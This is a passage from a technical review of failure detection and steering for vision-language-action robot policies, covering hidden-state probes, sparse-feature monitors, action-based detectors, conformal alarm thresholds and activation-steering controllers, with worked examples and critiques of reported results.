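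On a real Franka arm, the researchers collected 20 rollouts for each of six tasks, half of them failures. The paper reports an average step-level AUROC of 0.78 for the progress probe, the best of twelve monitors, but the six task values (0.87, 0.80, 0.81, 0.92, 0.66 and 0.26) average 0.72. A competing detector with a stated average of 0.69 has task values that average 0.76, which would put the progress probe second. Other rows have the same problem. For example, SAFE-MLP's stated average is 0.73, but its task values average 0.58. Pooling the steps of all tasks might explain the differences, although the table's caption calls the column an average across tasks.

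The score of 0.26 is from a task in which the robot pours coffee beans into a bowl. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the hidden states much. But when they trained the probe on other tasks and tested it on this one, it scored 0.84. With ten failed rollouts per task, neither number is reliable. In this test on unseen tasks, the per-task scores do match the stated averages, and the progress probe scores highest, at 0.81.

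### The steps before a failure

A probe meant to predict failures should learn from hidden states that come before them. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this idea in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* with a probe called VLA-TuG. The probe takes the tokens at one layer of the vision-language part of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7, averages those of each camera and of the instruction separately, and passes the three averages to an LSTM. The researchers compare four labelling schemes. All four give every step of a successful rollout the label 0, but they label failed rollouts differently.

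| Labelling scheme | Earlier steps | Last 2.4 seconds before the failure | Steps after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 1 | 1 | left out |
| Onset | 0 | 1 | left out |
| Post-onset | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trajectory (as in *SAFE*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

VLA-TuG uses the pre-onset scheme, which leaves out the steps after the failure. If those steps were included, the probe could learn what a dropped object looks like on the floor, which would help it recognise failures that have already happened but not predict them.

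Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, labelled the failure times from the videos. Its instructions defined the failure time as the earliest point when the mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, the point when a person would take over. The data consist of 3,180 simulated rollouts, of which 1,537 failed, and 399 rollouts of eight tasks on a real Kinova arm, of which 254 failed.

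Podolinsky and colleagues plot the early detection rate against the false-positive rate and take the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of 40 per cent, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 100. A detector that gave each rollout a random score at the first step and never changed it would get 20 on this scale, not 50. At any threshold it would flag equal shares of failures and successes, so its early detection rate would average 20 per cent over this range.

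In the table, "unseen" tasks are those that neither detector was trained on. LIBERO-X is a large set of simulated tasks with varied scenes. The researchers held out individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or a whole skill such as pushing buttons. They used GR00T N1.7 for both LIBERO-X and the real arm.

| Setting | VLA-TuG, familiar | SAFE-LSTM, familiar | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen |
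|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T N1.7 | 70.5 | 74.1 | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 | 64.6 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 67.0 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 | 62.5 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real arm | 47.6 | 44.5 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

Early detection is much harder on unseen tasks for both detectors, and on the real arm both score close to 20, the random score. VLA-TuG's clearest advantage is on new skills, where it scores 39.0 against 30.1, a nine-point difference that the paper describes as a 30 per cent improvement. The larger difference for π0.5 on LIBERO-10 is less certain, because VLA-TuG's score had a standard deviation of 21 points across splits.

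The comparison of labels supports the main idea, at least on LIBERO-X. On new skills, the pre-onset scheme scored 39.0, the onset scheme 25.5, the trajectory scheme 21.6 and the post-onset scheme 17.0. But SAFE-LSTM also uses trajectory labels and scored 30.1 on the same data, so about half of the gap between 39.0 and 21.6 must come from something other than the labels, such as how well each variant's training settings suited it. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with π0.5, the trajectory scheme scored slightly higher than the pre-onset scheme, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between splits.

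The pre-onset scheme labels even the first frame of a failed rollout as a failure, although the robot has not yet moved. A probe can predict failure from this frame only by judging the scene or the instruction, for example by detecting that the target is hard to see. This would work quite well in the LIBERO-10 data, because the researchers blocked part of the main camera's view in half of the rollouts to produce enough failures. Such an alarm is still useful because it warns the operator that an attempt is risky, but it does not show that the probe detected a developing mistake. Comparing failed and successful rollouts that start from the same scene would show whether the probe detects mistakes or only risky scenes.

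The scores also depend on when Gemini marked the failure. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure two seconds later, so that more alarms counted as early, VLA-TuG gained 2.1 to 2.4 points on unseen LIBERO-X tasks and SAFE-LSTM gained 3.5 to 4.0. The detectors stayed in the same order on LIBERO-X, but on the real arm a one-second shift put SAFE-LSTM ahead.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong object, which could help in choosing a response. At its first alarm on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, this prediction was correct in 20 to 26 per cent of cases, averaged over the types, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. A version trained without this output, and without another that describes the robot's current action, was at least as good at early detection in most settings.

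### Sparse features

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, change what the monitor reads. They first pass the hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector x of d numbers as a list of 4d numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, called a feature, has a fixed direction in the space of hidden states. Adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength aᵢ, gives an approximation x̂ of the original vector. Training minimises

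‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second, with its weight λ, keeps most features at zero. The aim is for each feature to correspond to a single fact about the scene or the coming action, whereas one coordinate of a hidden state usually mixes many.

The researchers name a feature if one fact from a fixed list, such as "the gripper closes next", is true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature is active. They then check the name on new rollouts. For every named feature, the monitor receives five numbers: whether the feature is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. The basic version of the monitor uses a weighted sum of these numbers as the failure score. Without the history of earlier frames, AUROC for OpenVLA fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on LIBERO-Object and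 from 0.92 to 0.79 on LIBERO-Goal.

Ahmed and colleagues label steps in nearly the opposite way to VLA-TuG. They use the steps after the failure as examples of failure and leave out the earlier steps of failed rollouts, so the monitor learns to recognise failures. In simulation, a rule sets the failure time automatically. The failure time is either the last time the robot dropped the object or the step by which 90 per cent of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached, whichever is earlier.

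Named features detected failures about as well as full hidden states. For π0.5 in simulation, with 77 failed and 88 successful test rollouts, AUROC was 0.991 with the features and 0.988 with the full hidden states. Alarms based on the features also came sooner, a median of 10 steps after the failure compared with 25. For OpenVLA, the two kinds of monitor scored within two points of each other on all three LIBERO suites.

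The features make an alarm easier to interpret. In one failed OpenVLA rollout, the main contributions to the score showed that the policy was about to close the gripper although no feature for a grasped bowl had been active. But a language model that wrote diagnoses from the record of features named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list of facts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish types of failure.

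They also compared the feature monitor with a simple time limit, which the study of progress probes did not do. The time limit raises an alarm once a rollout has lasted longer than 95 per cent of successful ones. Its median alarm came 49, 148 and 69 steps after the failure on the three OpenVLA suites, and 158 steps after it with π0.5. The feature monitor took 17, 28, 25 and 10 steps. Monitoring hidden states can therefore detect a failure much sooner than a time limit, though still only after it has happened.

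Some alarms came before the failure, and the two research groups interpret them differently. Podolinsky and colleagues count such an alarm as a success, while Ahmed and colleagues suspect that it may be a response to differences between episodes that existed from the start. Ahmed and colleagues prefer their best feature monitor for OpenVLA partly because only 7 to 21 per cent of its alarms came early, compared with 29 to 38 per cent for full hidden states on two of the suites. We cannot tell from an alarm's timing which interpretation is right, because a real forecast and a lucky guess about a difficult scene can come at the same time.

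On a real arm running π0.5, the basic feature monitor reached an AUROC of only 0.70 on a pot-and-stove task and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task. Full hidden states gave 0.74 and 0.61. The tests comprised 19 and 22 attempts, and the margins of error include chance. Too little data does not seem to explain the low scores, because when the researchers cut the OpenVLA data down to the same number of rollouts, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00.

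The difference came from how much of each recording showed the failure. On the real arm, the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 per cent of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure. In the simulated OpenVLA failures, which ran to the time limit, the share was 64 to 66 per cent. High scores in simulation may therefore depend on long stretches in which the robot has already failed and nobody intervenes. An operator would not allow such stretches when people or fragile objects are nearby.

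### Images, actions or hidden states

A monitor can predict failure without using the policy's hidden states. Bhardwaj and colleagues made the broadest comparison of inputs in their simulated test, which included several earlier detectors. They ran FAIL-Detect, which measures how unusual an input is compared with successful rollouts, once on images and once on hidden states. One part of FIPER measures how novel the images are, and another measures how uncertain the policy is about its actions. STAC checks whether successive action chunks agree with each other. The table gives AUROC for whole rollouts.

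| Monitor | Input | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, image version | images | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FIPER, image part | images | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, action part | actions | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| STAC | actions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| FAIL-Detect, hidden-state version | hidden states | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| SAFE-MLP | hidden states | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SAFE-LSTM | hidden states | 0.92 | 0.86 |
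| Progress probe | hidden states | 0.91 | 0.90 |

On familiar tasks, hidden states have a small advantage over images. On unseen tasks, the image monitors lose about 20 points, since a new task looks unusual whether or not the robot is failing. But FAIL-Detect loses even more when it uses hidden states. Hidden states alone are therefore not enough, and the probes that still work on new tasks are those that have learned about outcomes or progress. The action part of FIPER also still works well, probably because an uncertain policy is more likely to fail in any task.

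Robometer, which uses the video, reached 0.92 on the familiar tasks after fine-tuning on successes and failures. It has four billion parameters and took about 550 milliseconds per estimate, whereas the progress probe took less than a tenth of a millisecond. For a robot that replans several times a second, a half-second delay would use up much of the warning time.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for reading only actions. Its detector computes two numbers each time the policy outputs a chunk of actions. The first is the mean squared difference between the new chunk and the previous one over the steps they share, which is large when the policy keeps changing its plan. The second is the size of the chunk, √(Σ a²) over all its action values a, which is large when the policy commands big corrections. A small LSTM and an MLP turn these numbers into a failure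 score, with the rollout's outcome as the label for every step. The detector works with closed policies, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. However, it doesn't rely on actions alone, because it also receives the task description and the elapsed time as a share of the time limit.

Huang and colleagues measured AUROC over the first quarter of each simulated rollout. On unseen tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.74 and SAFE-MLP 0.65 across four combinations of policy and benchmark. On familiar tasks the results were closer, and a SAFE detector was ahead in two of five combinations. Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states mix the robot's behaviour with the scene's appearance, so a probe on them overfits to its training scenes.

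However, the measure may favour ActProbe. The wording suggests that "the first quarter" refers to each rollout's own length. If so, it contains more steps in a long failure than in a short success. The elapsed-time input would then be higher in the failures by the end of that quarter, and a detector could separate the two groups partly by using this input.

When Podolinsky and colleagues trained ActProbe on their own data, the ranking reversed. On unseen simulated tasks, ActProbe's early-detection scores were between 13.6 and 30.1, around the level of a random score, while SAFE-LSTM's were between 30.1 and 51.2. Differences in measures and benchmarks may explain some of the conflict, and the kind of failure could matter too. In 37 per cent of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot went for the wrong object. A policy can do that with steady plans and ordinary movements, so an action monitor would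 have nothing to detect. Each team found its own detector to be the best overall, so the detectors still need an independent test.

Huang and colleagues also tried three detectors on a Unitree humanoid robot, using 12 recorded rollouts of each of two tasks that were new to the detectors. A detector was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed rollout or stayed silent in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 6 of the 12 rollouts on the first task and 5 on the second, SAFE-MLP in 2 and 3, and a version of STAC in 0 and 1. For each task, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been correct in at least 6 rollouts, yet Huang and colleagues present the results as successful transfer from simulation to a real robot.

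## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when the failure score rises above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the robot often stops unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the monitor misses failures. Developers usually choose the threshold using a calibration set of rollouts with known outcomes that they did not use to train the probe. Statistical methods can then guarantee a limit on false alarms, but only for rollouts that resemble the calibration set.

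### Steps and rollouts

The simplest rule is to pool the scores from every step of the successful calibration rollouts and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that 5 per cent of the scores lie above it. But the monitor checks the score at every step, and a single score above the threshold raises the alarm. If the steps were independent, a successful rollout of 20 steps would raise a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. With 100 steps, the probability would be 0.994.

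Successive scores are similar, so the false-positive rate is usually lower than these figures, but the percentile doesn't show by how much. To limit false alarms per rollout, the developer has to count rollouts instead of steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues define the false-positive rate this way, as the probability that the score crosses the threshold at any step of a successful rollout.

### One threshold for the whole rollout

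Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past cases to set limits for the next one. The simplest version for robots, which Podolinsky and colleagues call max-conformal, reduces each successful calibration rollout to its highest score. If there are n such rollouts and the developer tolerates a false-positive rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these highest scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

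and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose nine successful rollouts have highest scores of 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.38, 0.41, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.72, and α is 20 per cent. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the threshold is 0.55. If a tenth successful rollout is exchangeable with these nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.55 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/10. The argument works for any probe, even a bad one, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

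A stricter limit needs more data. With nine rollouts and an α of 5 per cent, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score to use as a threshold. The monitor could guarantee the limit only by never raising an alarm. A limit of 5 per cent needs at least 19 successful rollouts, and 1 per cent needs 99. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for each calibration on their real robot arm, so they could not set a limit below about 7 per cent.

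The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. With 80 successes and a limit of 20 per cent, the true false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points across calibration sets, and it exceeds 20 per cent for nearly half of them. The guarantee averages over tasks as well. If a robot performs ten tasks equally often, an overall false-positive rate of 5 per cent could mean that the alarm is raised in half of the successful attempts at one task and in none at the other nine.

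### A threshold that changes over time

A constant threshold works poorly for a score that rises during normal operation, such as SAFE-MLP's running sum. It has to be high enough to avoid false alarms at the end of a successful rollout, which makes it too high to catch problems near the start. *SAFE* therefore uses a threshold that changes from step to step, constructed with the method from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the FAIL-Detect monitor.

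The developer splits the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the average score μₜ at each step and a typical spread wₜ, which is the largest distance from the average once the most extreme rollouts have been left out. For each rollout in the second group, the developer computes its largest deviation from the average, measured in units of the spread:

D = max over t of (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ

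(The paper prints the difference in the opposite order, which would measure how far a score falls below the average.) Applying the conformal rank rule to the values of D gives a single number h, and the threshold at step t is μₜ + h·wₜ.

Here is an invented example with three steps, four rollouts in the second group and an α of 20 per cent.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
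| Average μₜ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | |
| Spread wₜ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Rollout 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| Rollout 2 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Rollout 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Rollout 4 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Threshold | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.70 | |

With four rollouts, k = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so h is the largest D, 1.5. A new rollout with scores of 0.12, 0.38 and 0.45 raises an alarm at step 2. Max-conformal would set a constant threshold of 0.70 from the same four rollouts, and the new rollout would stay below it. Because each D covers a whole rollout, checking the score at every step does not inflate the false-positive rate.

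Xu and colleagues compared the time-varying threshold with a constant one in eight simulated settings, using STAC, the monitor that checks whether successive action chunks agree. The time-varying threshold made the alarms earlier in all eight settings but less accurate in three. In a task where the robot puts a square nut on a peg, the average alarm came at step 119 with the time-varying threshold and at step 352 with the constant one. Successful attempts at this task take 151 steps on average, so the alarms with the constant threshold came too late to be useful.

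In their hardware tests, they set α to 5 per cent. The rank rule then needs 19 successes for computing h, but five of eight configurations had only 12 to 18. The shortfall has a small effect, since setting the threshold at the largest of 12 deviations still limits false positives to 1/13, or 7.7 per cent.

### Limiting missed failures as well

Neither kind of conformal threshold guarantees that a monitor will detect failures. A monitor that produced random scores could stay within its false-positive limit and still be useless. For VLA-TuG, the probe trained on the steps before a failure, Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which can limit several kinds of error at once. It treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The user chooses a risk, defined in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and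 Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) as the average loss on a new case, and sets a limit for it. The method returns thresholds that keep the risk within that limit with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

VLA-TuG measures two risks, the false-positive rate and the share of failures that happen without a prior alarm. The developer might require a false-positive rate of at most 20 per cent and alarms before at least 35 per cent of failures. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, the method assumes that the threshold violates at least one of these targets and calculates how unlikely the calibration results would be in that case.

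If the true false-positive rate were exactly 20 per cent, 80 successful calibration rollouts would produce 16 false alarms on average. The probability of six or fewer would be 0.0018, and of seven or fewer, 0.0053. These probabilities are p-values, and a small one is evidence that the true rate is below the 20 per cent limit. The method computes a second p-value from the failed rollouts in the same way and keeps the larger of the two, so a threshold passes only if there is good evidence that it meets both targets.

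Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If the developer expects certain thresholds to do well, they can test the candidates in a fixed order and stop at the first that does not pass, without correcting for the number of tests. But here the good thresholds lie in the middle, because low ones cause too many false alarms and high ones miss too many failures. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start from 40 places in the list and divide the permitted error, δ = 0.1, equally among them. A threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.1/40 = 0.0025. In the example, certifying a false-alarm limit of 20 per cent requires no more than six false alarms in 80 successes, or 7.5 per cent.

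The method selects the passing threshold with the highest early detection rate on the calibration set. If none passes, it abstains, and the developer learns before deployment that the data do not support the targets.

### VLA-TuG's fourteen runs

The calibration experiment had 14 runs on LIBERO-X: three with held-out tasks, three with new combinations and eight that each held out a different skill. Each calibration set contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. In every run that Learn-then-Test certified, both targets were met on new rollouts of the seen tasks. The table shows the results on unseen tasks, with max-conformal calibration of the same probe for comparison.

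| False-positive limit | Early detection target | Runs certified | Certified runs that met the false-positive limit | Certified runs that met the early detection target | Max-conformal runs that met the false-positive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% |
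| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% |

For false-positive limits of 15 to 50 per cent, Learn-then-Test abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. It could not have abstained in more than seven, because for each limit Podolinsky and colleagues report the highest early detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs. At a limit of 10 per cent, it failed to certify even 10 per cent early detection in more than half of the runs.

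They also argue that conformal methods can give a false sense of safety, because max-conformal met its limit in only 57 to 71 per cent of runs on seen tasks. But its guarantee applies to the average across runs, so many individual runs can exceed the limit. The average false-positive rate on seen tasks was 9.3 per cent for a limit of 10 and 19.2 per cent for a limit of 20, roughly consistent with this guarantee. That may be enough for a manufacturer with thousands of separately calibrated robots, but the owner of a single robot needs a guarantee for that one.

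On unseen tasks, max-conformal far exceeded its limit on false positives, averaging a rate of 37.2 per cent when the limit was 20 per cent. The time-varying threshold from *SAFE* did little better. For limits of 15 per cent and above, it met the limit in at most 29 per cent of runs.

Learn-then-Test did better mainly because it starts with a wide safety margin. With a limit of 20 per cent, its false-positive rate averaged only 10.4 per cent on seen tasks, so it stayed under the limit even when it rose to 15.5 per cent on unseen tasks. A developer could get a similar margin from max-conformal by setting the limit to 10 per cent. At that setting, max-conformal had false-positive rates of 9.3 per cent on seen tasks and 15.6 per cent on unseen ones, and it detected 35.3 per cent of unseen failures early, compared with 37.0 per cent for Learn-then-Test at a limit of 20 per cent. The averages cover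 different runs, since Learn-then-Test abstained in half of them, but they suggest that under distribution shift, the size of the margin matters more than the choice of method.

The percentages for unseen tasks are each based on only seven to ten certified runs. The three runs with held-out tasks share the same unseen tasks, as do the three with new combinations. The table counts the two targets separately. At a limit of 20 per cent, five of the seven certified runs met the false-positive limit and four met the early detection target, so as few as two may have met both.

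Podolinsky and colleagues did not attempt this experiment on the real arm because they had too few successes. Even if none of the 12 to 14 successes had raised an alarm, the lowest false-positive limit they could have certified at a p-value of 0.0025 was 35 to 39 per cent. Certifying a limit of 5 per cent at that p-value would take 117 successes without a false alarm.

### Where exchangeability fails

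All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration and deployment rollouts would not change their joint distribution. New tasks break this assumption if successful attempts at them tend to have higher scores than successful attempts at familiar tasks. More successful attempts then cross the threshold and cause false alarms, even though the threshold was calculated correctly. *SAFE* had this problem when it calibrated on seen tasks and tested on unseen ones. The false positive rate stayed close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

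It can also happen when the task stays the same. Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors for two real robot arms under familiar conditions, then tested them on rollouts that began with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Some monitors flagged nearly every successful rollout. Xu and colleagues suggest that these rollouts were often slow or jerky, and that some perhaps should have counted as failures. They also tried recalibrating the monitors with successful rollouts from the changed setting. This suits a robot that will stay in that setting, but someone has to collect those rollouts before the monitor is reliable.

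Some violations are less obvious. Bhardwaj and colleagues set their threshold on a held-out fifth of the successful demonstrations, but the monitor runs on the policy's own attempts, which may proceed at a different pace. *SAFE* used the same rollouts to choose the detector's settings and to calibrate its threshold. Because the settings were chosen to work well on those rollouts, new successes may score somewhat higher. Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this by using a separate set for each step.

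A change to the policy has a similar effect, because it changes the hidden states that the probe reads. *SAFECAST* (2026), a follow-up to *SAFE* that studies failure detection under distribution shift, keeps the policy fixed during probe training, calibration and testing. After an update, a developer would have to calibrate again. The computation is quick (VLA-TuG trains in seven seconds and calibrates in under two milliseconds), but collecting the new rollouts takes time on the robot. The guarantee also holds only until the first alarm. If someone corrects the motion and lets the policy continue, the rest of the rollout no longer resembles the calibration rollouts, in which nobody intervened.

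### How often an alarm is right

Even when exchangeability holds, a low false-positive rate is not enough to make an alarm trustworthy. *SAFE* describes a score above the threshold as grounds to declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", but α is the probability of an alarm given that the rollout succeeds. An operator who hears the alarm needs the probability of failure given the alarm, which also depends on how often the policy fails.

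Suppose a monitor detects 70 per cent of failures and raises an alarm in 20 per cent of successful rollouts. The table shows the results for 1,000 rollouts at each of three failure rates.

| Rollouts that fail | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% |
| 100 | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| 20 | 14 | 196 | 7% |

In general, if π is the share of rollouts that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

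P(failure | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The share of alarms that are correct is the share of all rollouts that fail and raise an alarm, divided by the share that raise an alarm. With the same monitor, 75 per cent of alarms would be correct on OpenVLA, which fails in 46.3 per cent of LIBERO-10 rollouts, but only 38 per cent would be correct on π0, which fails in 14.8 per cent.

Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum from this formula by replacing f with their false-positive limit and d with their early detection target. This is cautious because the total detection rate can only be higher. For limits of 15 to 50 per cent, the minimum was between 58 and 71 per cent. It held in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70 to 100 per cent of certified runs on unseen ones. These figures depend on the policy's failure rate, which was 58 per cent in its LIBERO-X rollouts. With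 a false-positive limit of 20 per cent and an early detection target of 35 per cent, the guaranteed minimum is 71 per cent at that failure rate but only 16 per cent for a policy that fails in one rollout out of ten.

A monitor that seems useful during development can therefore become a nuisance as the policy improves, even if the monitor does not change. Its alarms are still informative. When one rollout in ten fails, an alarm raises the probability of failure from 10 to 28 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 4 per cent. Whether 28 per cent justifies stopping the robot depends on how disruptive a false alarm is and how much damage a missed failure would do.

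For 78 per cent of alarms to remain correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20 to 2.2 per cent when one rollout in ten fails, and to 0.4 per cent when one in fifty fails. Max-conformal needs at least 249 successful rollouts to set a limit of 0.4 per cent. For the same limit, Learn-then-Test, with the settings used for VLA-TuG, would need nearly 1,500 successful rollouts with no false alarms.

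Certifying early detection requires failed rollouts as well as successful ones, and a reliable policy rarely fails. VLA-TuG had about a hundred failures for each calibration. If a policy failed once in fifty rollouts, collecting that many would take about 5,000 rollouts. Developers could instead provoke failures, for example by blocking a camera, but the certified detection rate would then apply to the provoked failures and not necessarily to those that occur in normal use.

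## Steering by editing hidden states

Activation steering changes a policy's hidden states while the robot is moving, so that the policy itself computes a different action, whereas an alarm only warns the operator. The weights stay frozen, and the edit usually adds a vector at one or a few layers, which takes almost no time. The hard part is choosing the vector. Researchers have derived it from the words that a network's internal vectors stand for, the weights of a probe, the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the differences between successful and failed rollouts.

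### Switching on a word

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, find their edits without collecting any data. They work on the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + fₘ(x)·vₘ

The weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input x, but the value vectors vᵢ are the same for every input. OpenVLA has about 352,000 of them. The model's output layer takes a hidden state and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each value vector has as many entries as that hidden state, so Häon and colleagues could feed each one to the output layer on its own and look at the highest-scoring tokens. For several vectors in OpenVLA, these were different spellings of "up".

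To steer the policy, researchers choose a group of value vectors whose top tokens match a word and fix the weights of these vectors at a constant, whatever the input. The network computes all the other weights as usual.

The simulation tests ran OpenVLA on the ten long LIBERO tasks with groups of 10 or 20 vectors for "fast" and for "slow". The gripper moved 27.7 per cent further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. This figure does not compare either edit with the unsteered policy, and it measures motion rather than task success. Groups for "up" from the second half of the network's layers moved the gripper about twelve times as far as groups from the first half.

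The hardware test used π0-FAST on a UR5 arm. Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of two tasks. In one, the operator carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height. In the other, the operator moved a toy seal to a plate at one of three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers then switched on six value vectors at a time and recorded ten rollouts for each condition.

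The "low" edit produced the lowest paths and the "slow" edit the smallest movements per step. The "high" and "fast" edits made little difference, possibly because the policy already moved fairly high and fast. Random value vectors also had little effect. Adding the words to the prompt worked less well than steering, but the resulting prompts were oddly worded, such as "low place penguin in basket", and unlike any used in fine-tuning.

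The speed test shows that the edit shortens the next commanded movement, but not that a steered robot would finish the task more slowly. At every step, the researchers computed the action for each condition, but the robot executed only the unsteered one. The "slow" group also included vectors for "safe", and the "fast" group vectors for "risk", so we can't attribute the effect to a single word. Häon and colleagues warn that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that a group for "slow" may mix slow, careful behaviour with slow behaviour where the robot is stuck.

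### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues start from a measurable quantity instead of a word. For example, a linear probe, ŷ = w·h + b, might estimate from the hidden state h how high the arm is lifting an object, and the user might want to keep that estimate between y_min and y_max. Adding a vector u to h changes the estimate to ŷ + w·u. The controller adds the shortest u that brings the estimate into the interval, because a small edit is less likely to disrupt the rest of the computation.

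Any u has a part along w and a part v at right angles to it, so we can write u = c·w + v, with w·v = 0. Then

w·u = c‖w‖²  and  ‖u‖² = c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

The part v makes the edit longer without moving the estimate, so the shortest edit has v = 0. If ŷ is above y_max, the estimate has to fall by at least ŷ − y_max, and any further reduction would again lengthen the edit. The estimate should therefore land exactly on the limit, which requires c = (y_max − ŷ)/‖w‖². The result is

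u = (y_max − ŷ) · w/‖w‖²

If ŷ is below y_min, the same formula applies with y_min in place of y_max. If ŷ is inside the interval, u is zero, so the policy runs unchanged.

As an example, take a hidden state with only two numbers, a probe with w = (3, 4) and b = 0, and an upper limit of 0.10. For h = (0.02, 0.03), the estimate is 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18, which is 0.08 too high. Since ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25,

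u = (−0.08/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.0096, −0.0128)

The edited state is (0.0104, 0.0172), and the new estimate is 0.0312 + 0.0688 = 0.10. The edit has a length of 0.016. Changing only the first number could also bring the estimate to 0.10, but it would take an edit of −0.0267, which is two thirds longer.

In a real policy, the probe reads the average of N token vectors, so the controller adds u to every token. This is again the smallest possible change. If token j changes by δⱼ and these changes average to u, then

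Σ‖δⱼ‖² = N‖u‖² + Σ‖δⱼ − u‖²

and the last term disappears only if every token changes by exactly u.

The controller computes a new edit at each step from the current estimate. Adding the same vector at every step moves all estimates by the same amount, so it can bring their average into the interval while leaving many individual estimates outside. The controller's whole procedure lengthens inference by about 1 per cent.

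To test whether the robot's motion follows the estimate, Buurmeijer and colleagues first added fixed multiples of w to the hidden states at a single layer of π0 and π0-FAST, using data from 50 LIBERO episodes. Larger multiples generally produced larger average changes in the commanded motion, for all three directions of movement and all three of rotation. The gripper command responded less regularly. Edits in later layers had less effect, perhaps partly because the hidden states there are larger, so an edit of the same size changes them proportionally less.

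The mathematical guarantee covers only the probe's estimate. In the example, suppose the height of the lift actually depended on 4h₁ − 3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the hidden state. The edit changes this quantity by 4 × (−0.0096) − 3 × (−0.0128) = 0. The estimate would fall from 0.18 to exactly 0.10, but the arm would still lift the object to the same height. Any bias in the probe would also carry over into the edit.

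### What the robot does under the controller

Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore ran π0.5 in closed loop, first with limits on height. In one LIBERO-Spatial test, the arm had to lift the object no more than 10 centimetres while carrying it, and in a second test at least 20 centimetres. Each method had 100 rollouts. The controller kept the policy within the limits much more often, and task success remained high. Prompts had practically no effect. With value vectors, the policy met the upper limit in about 74 per cent of rollouts and the lower limit in none.

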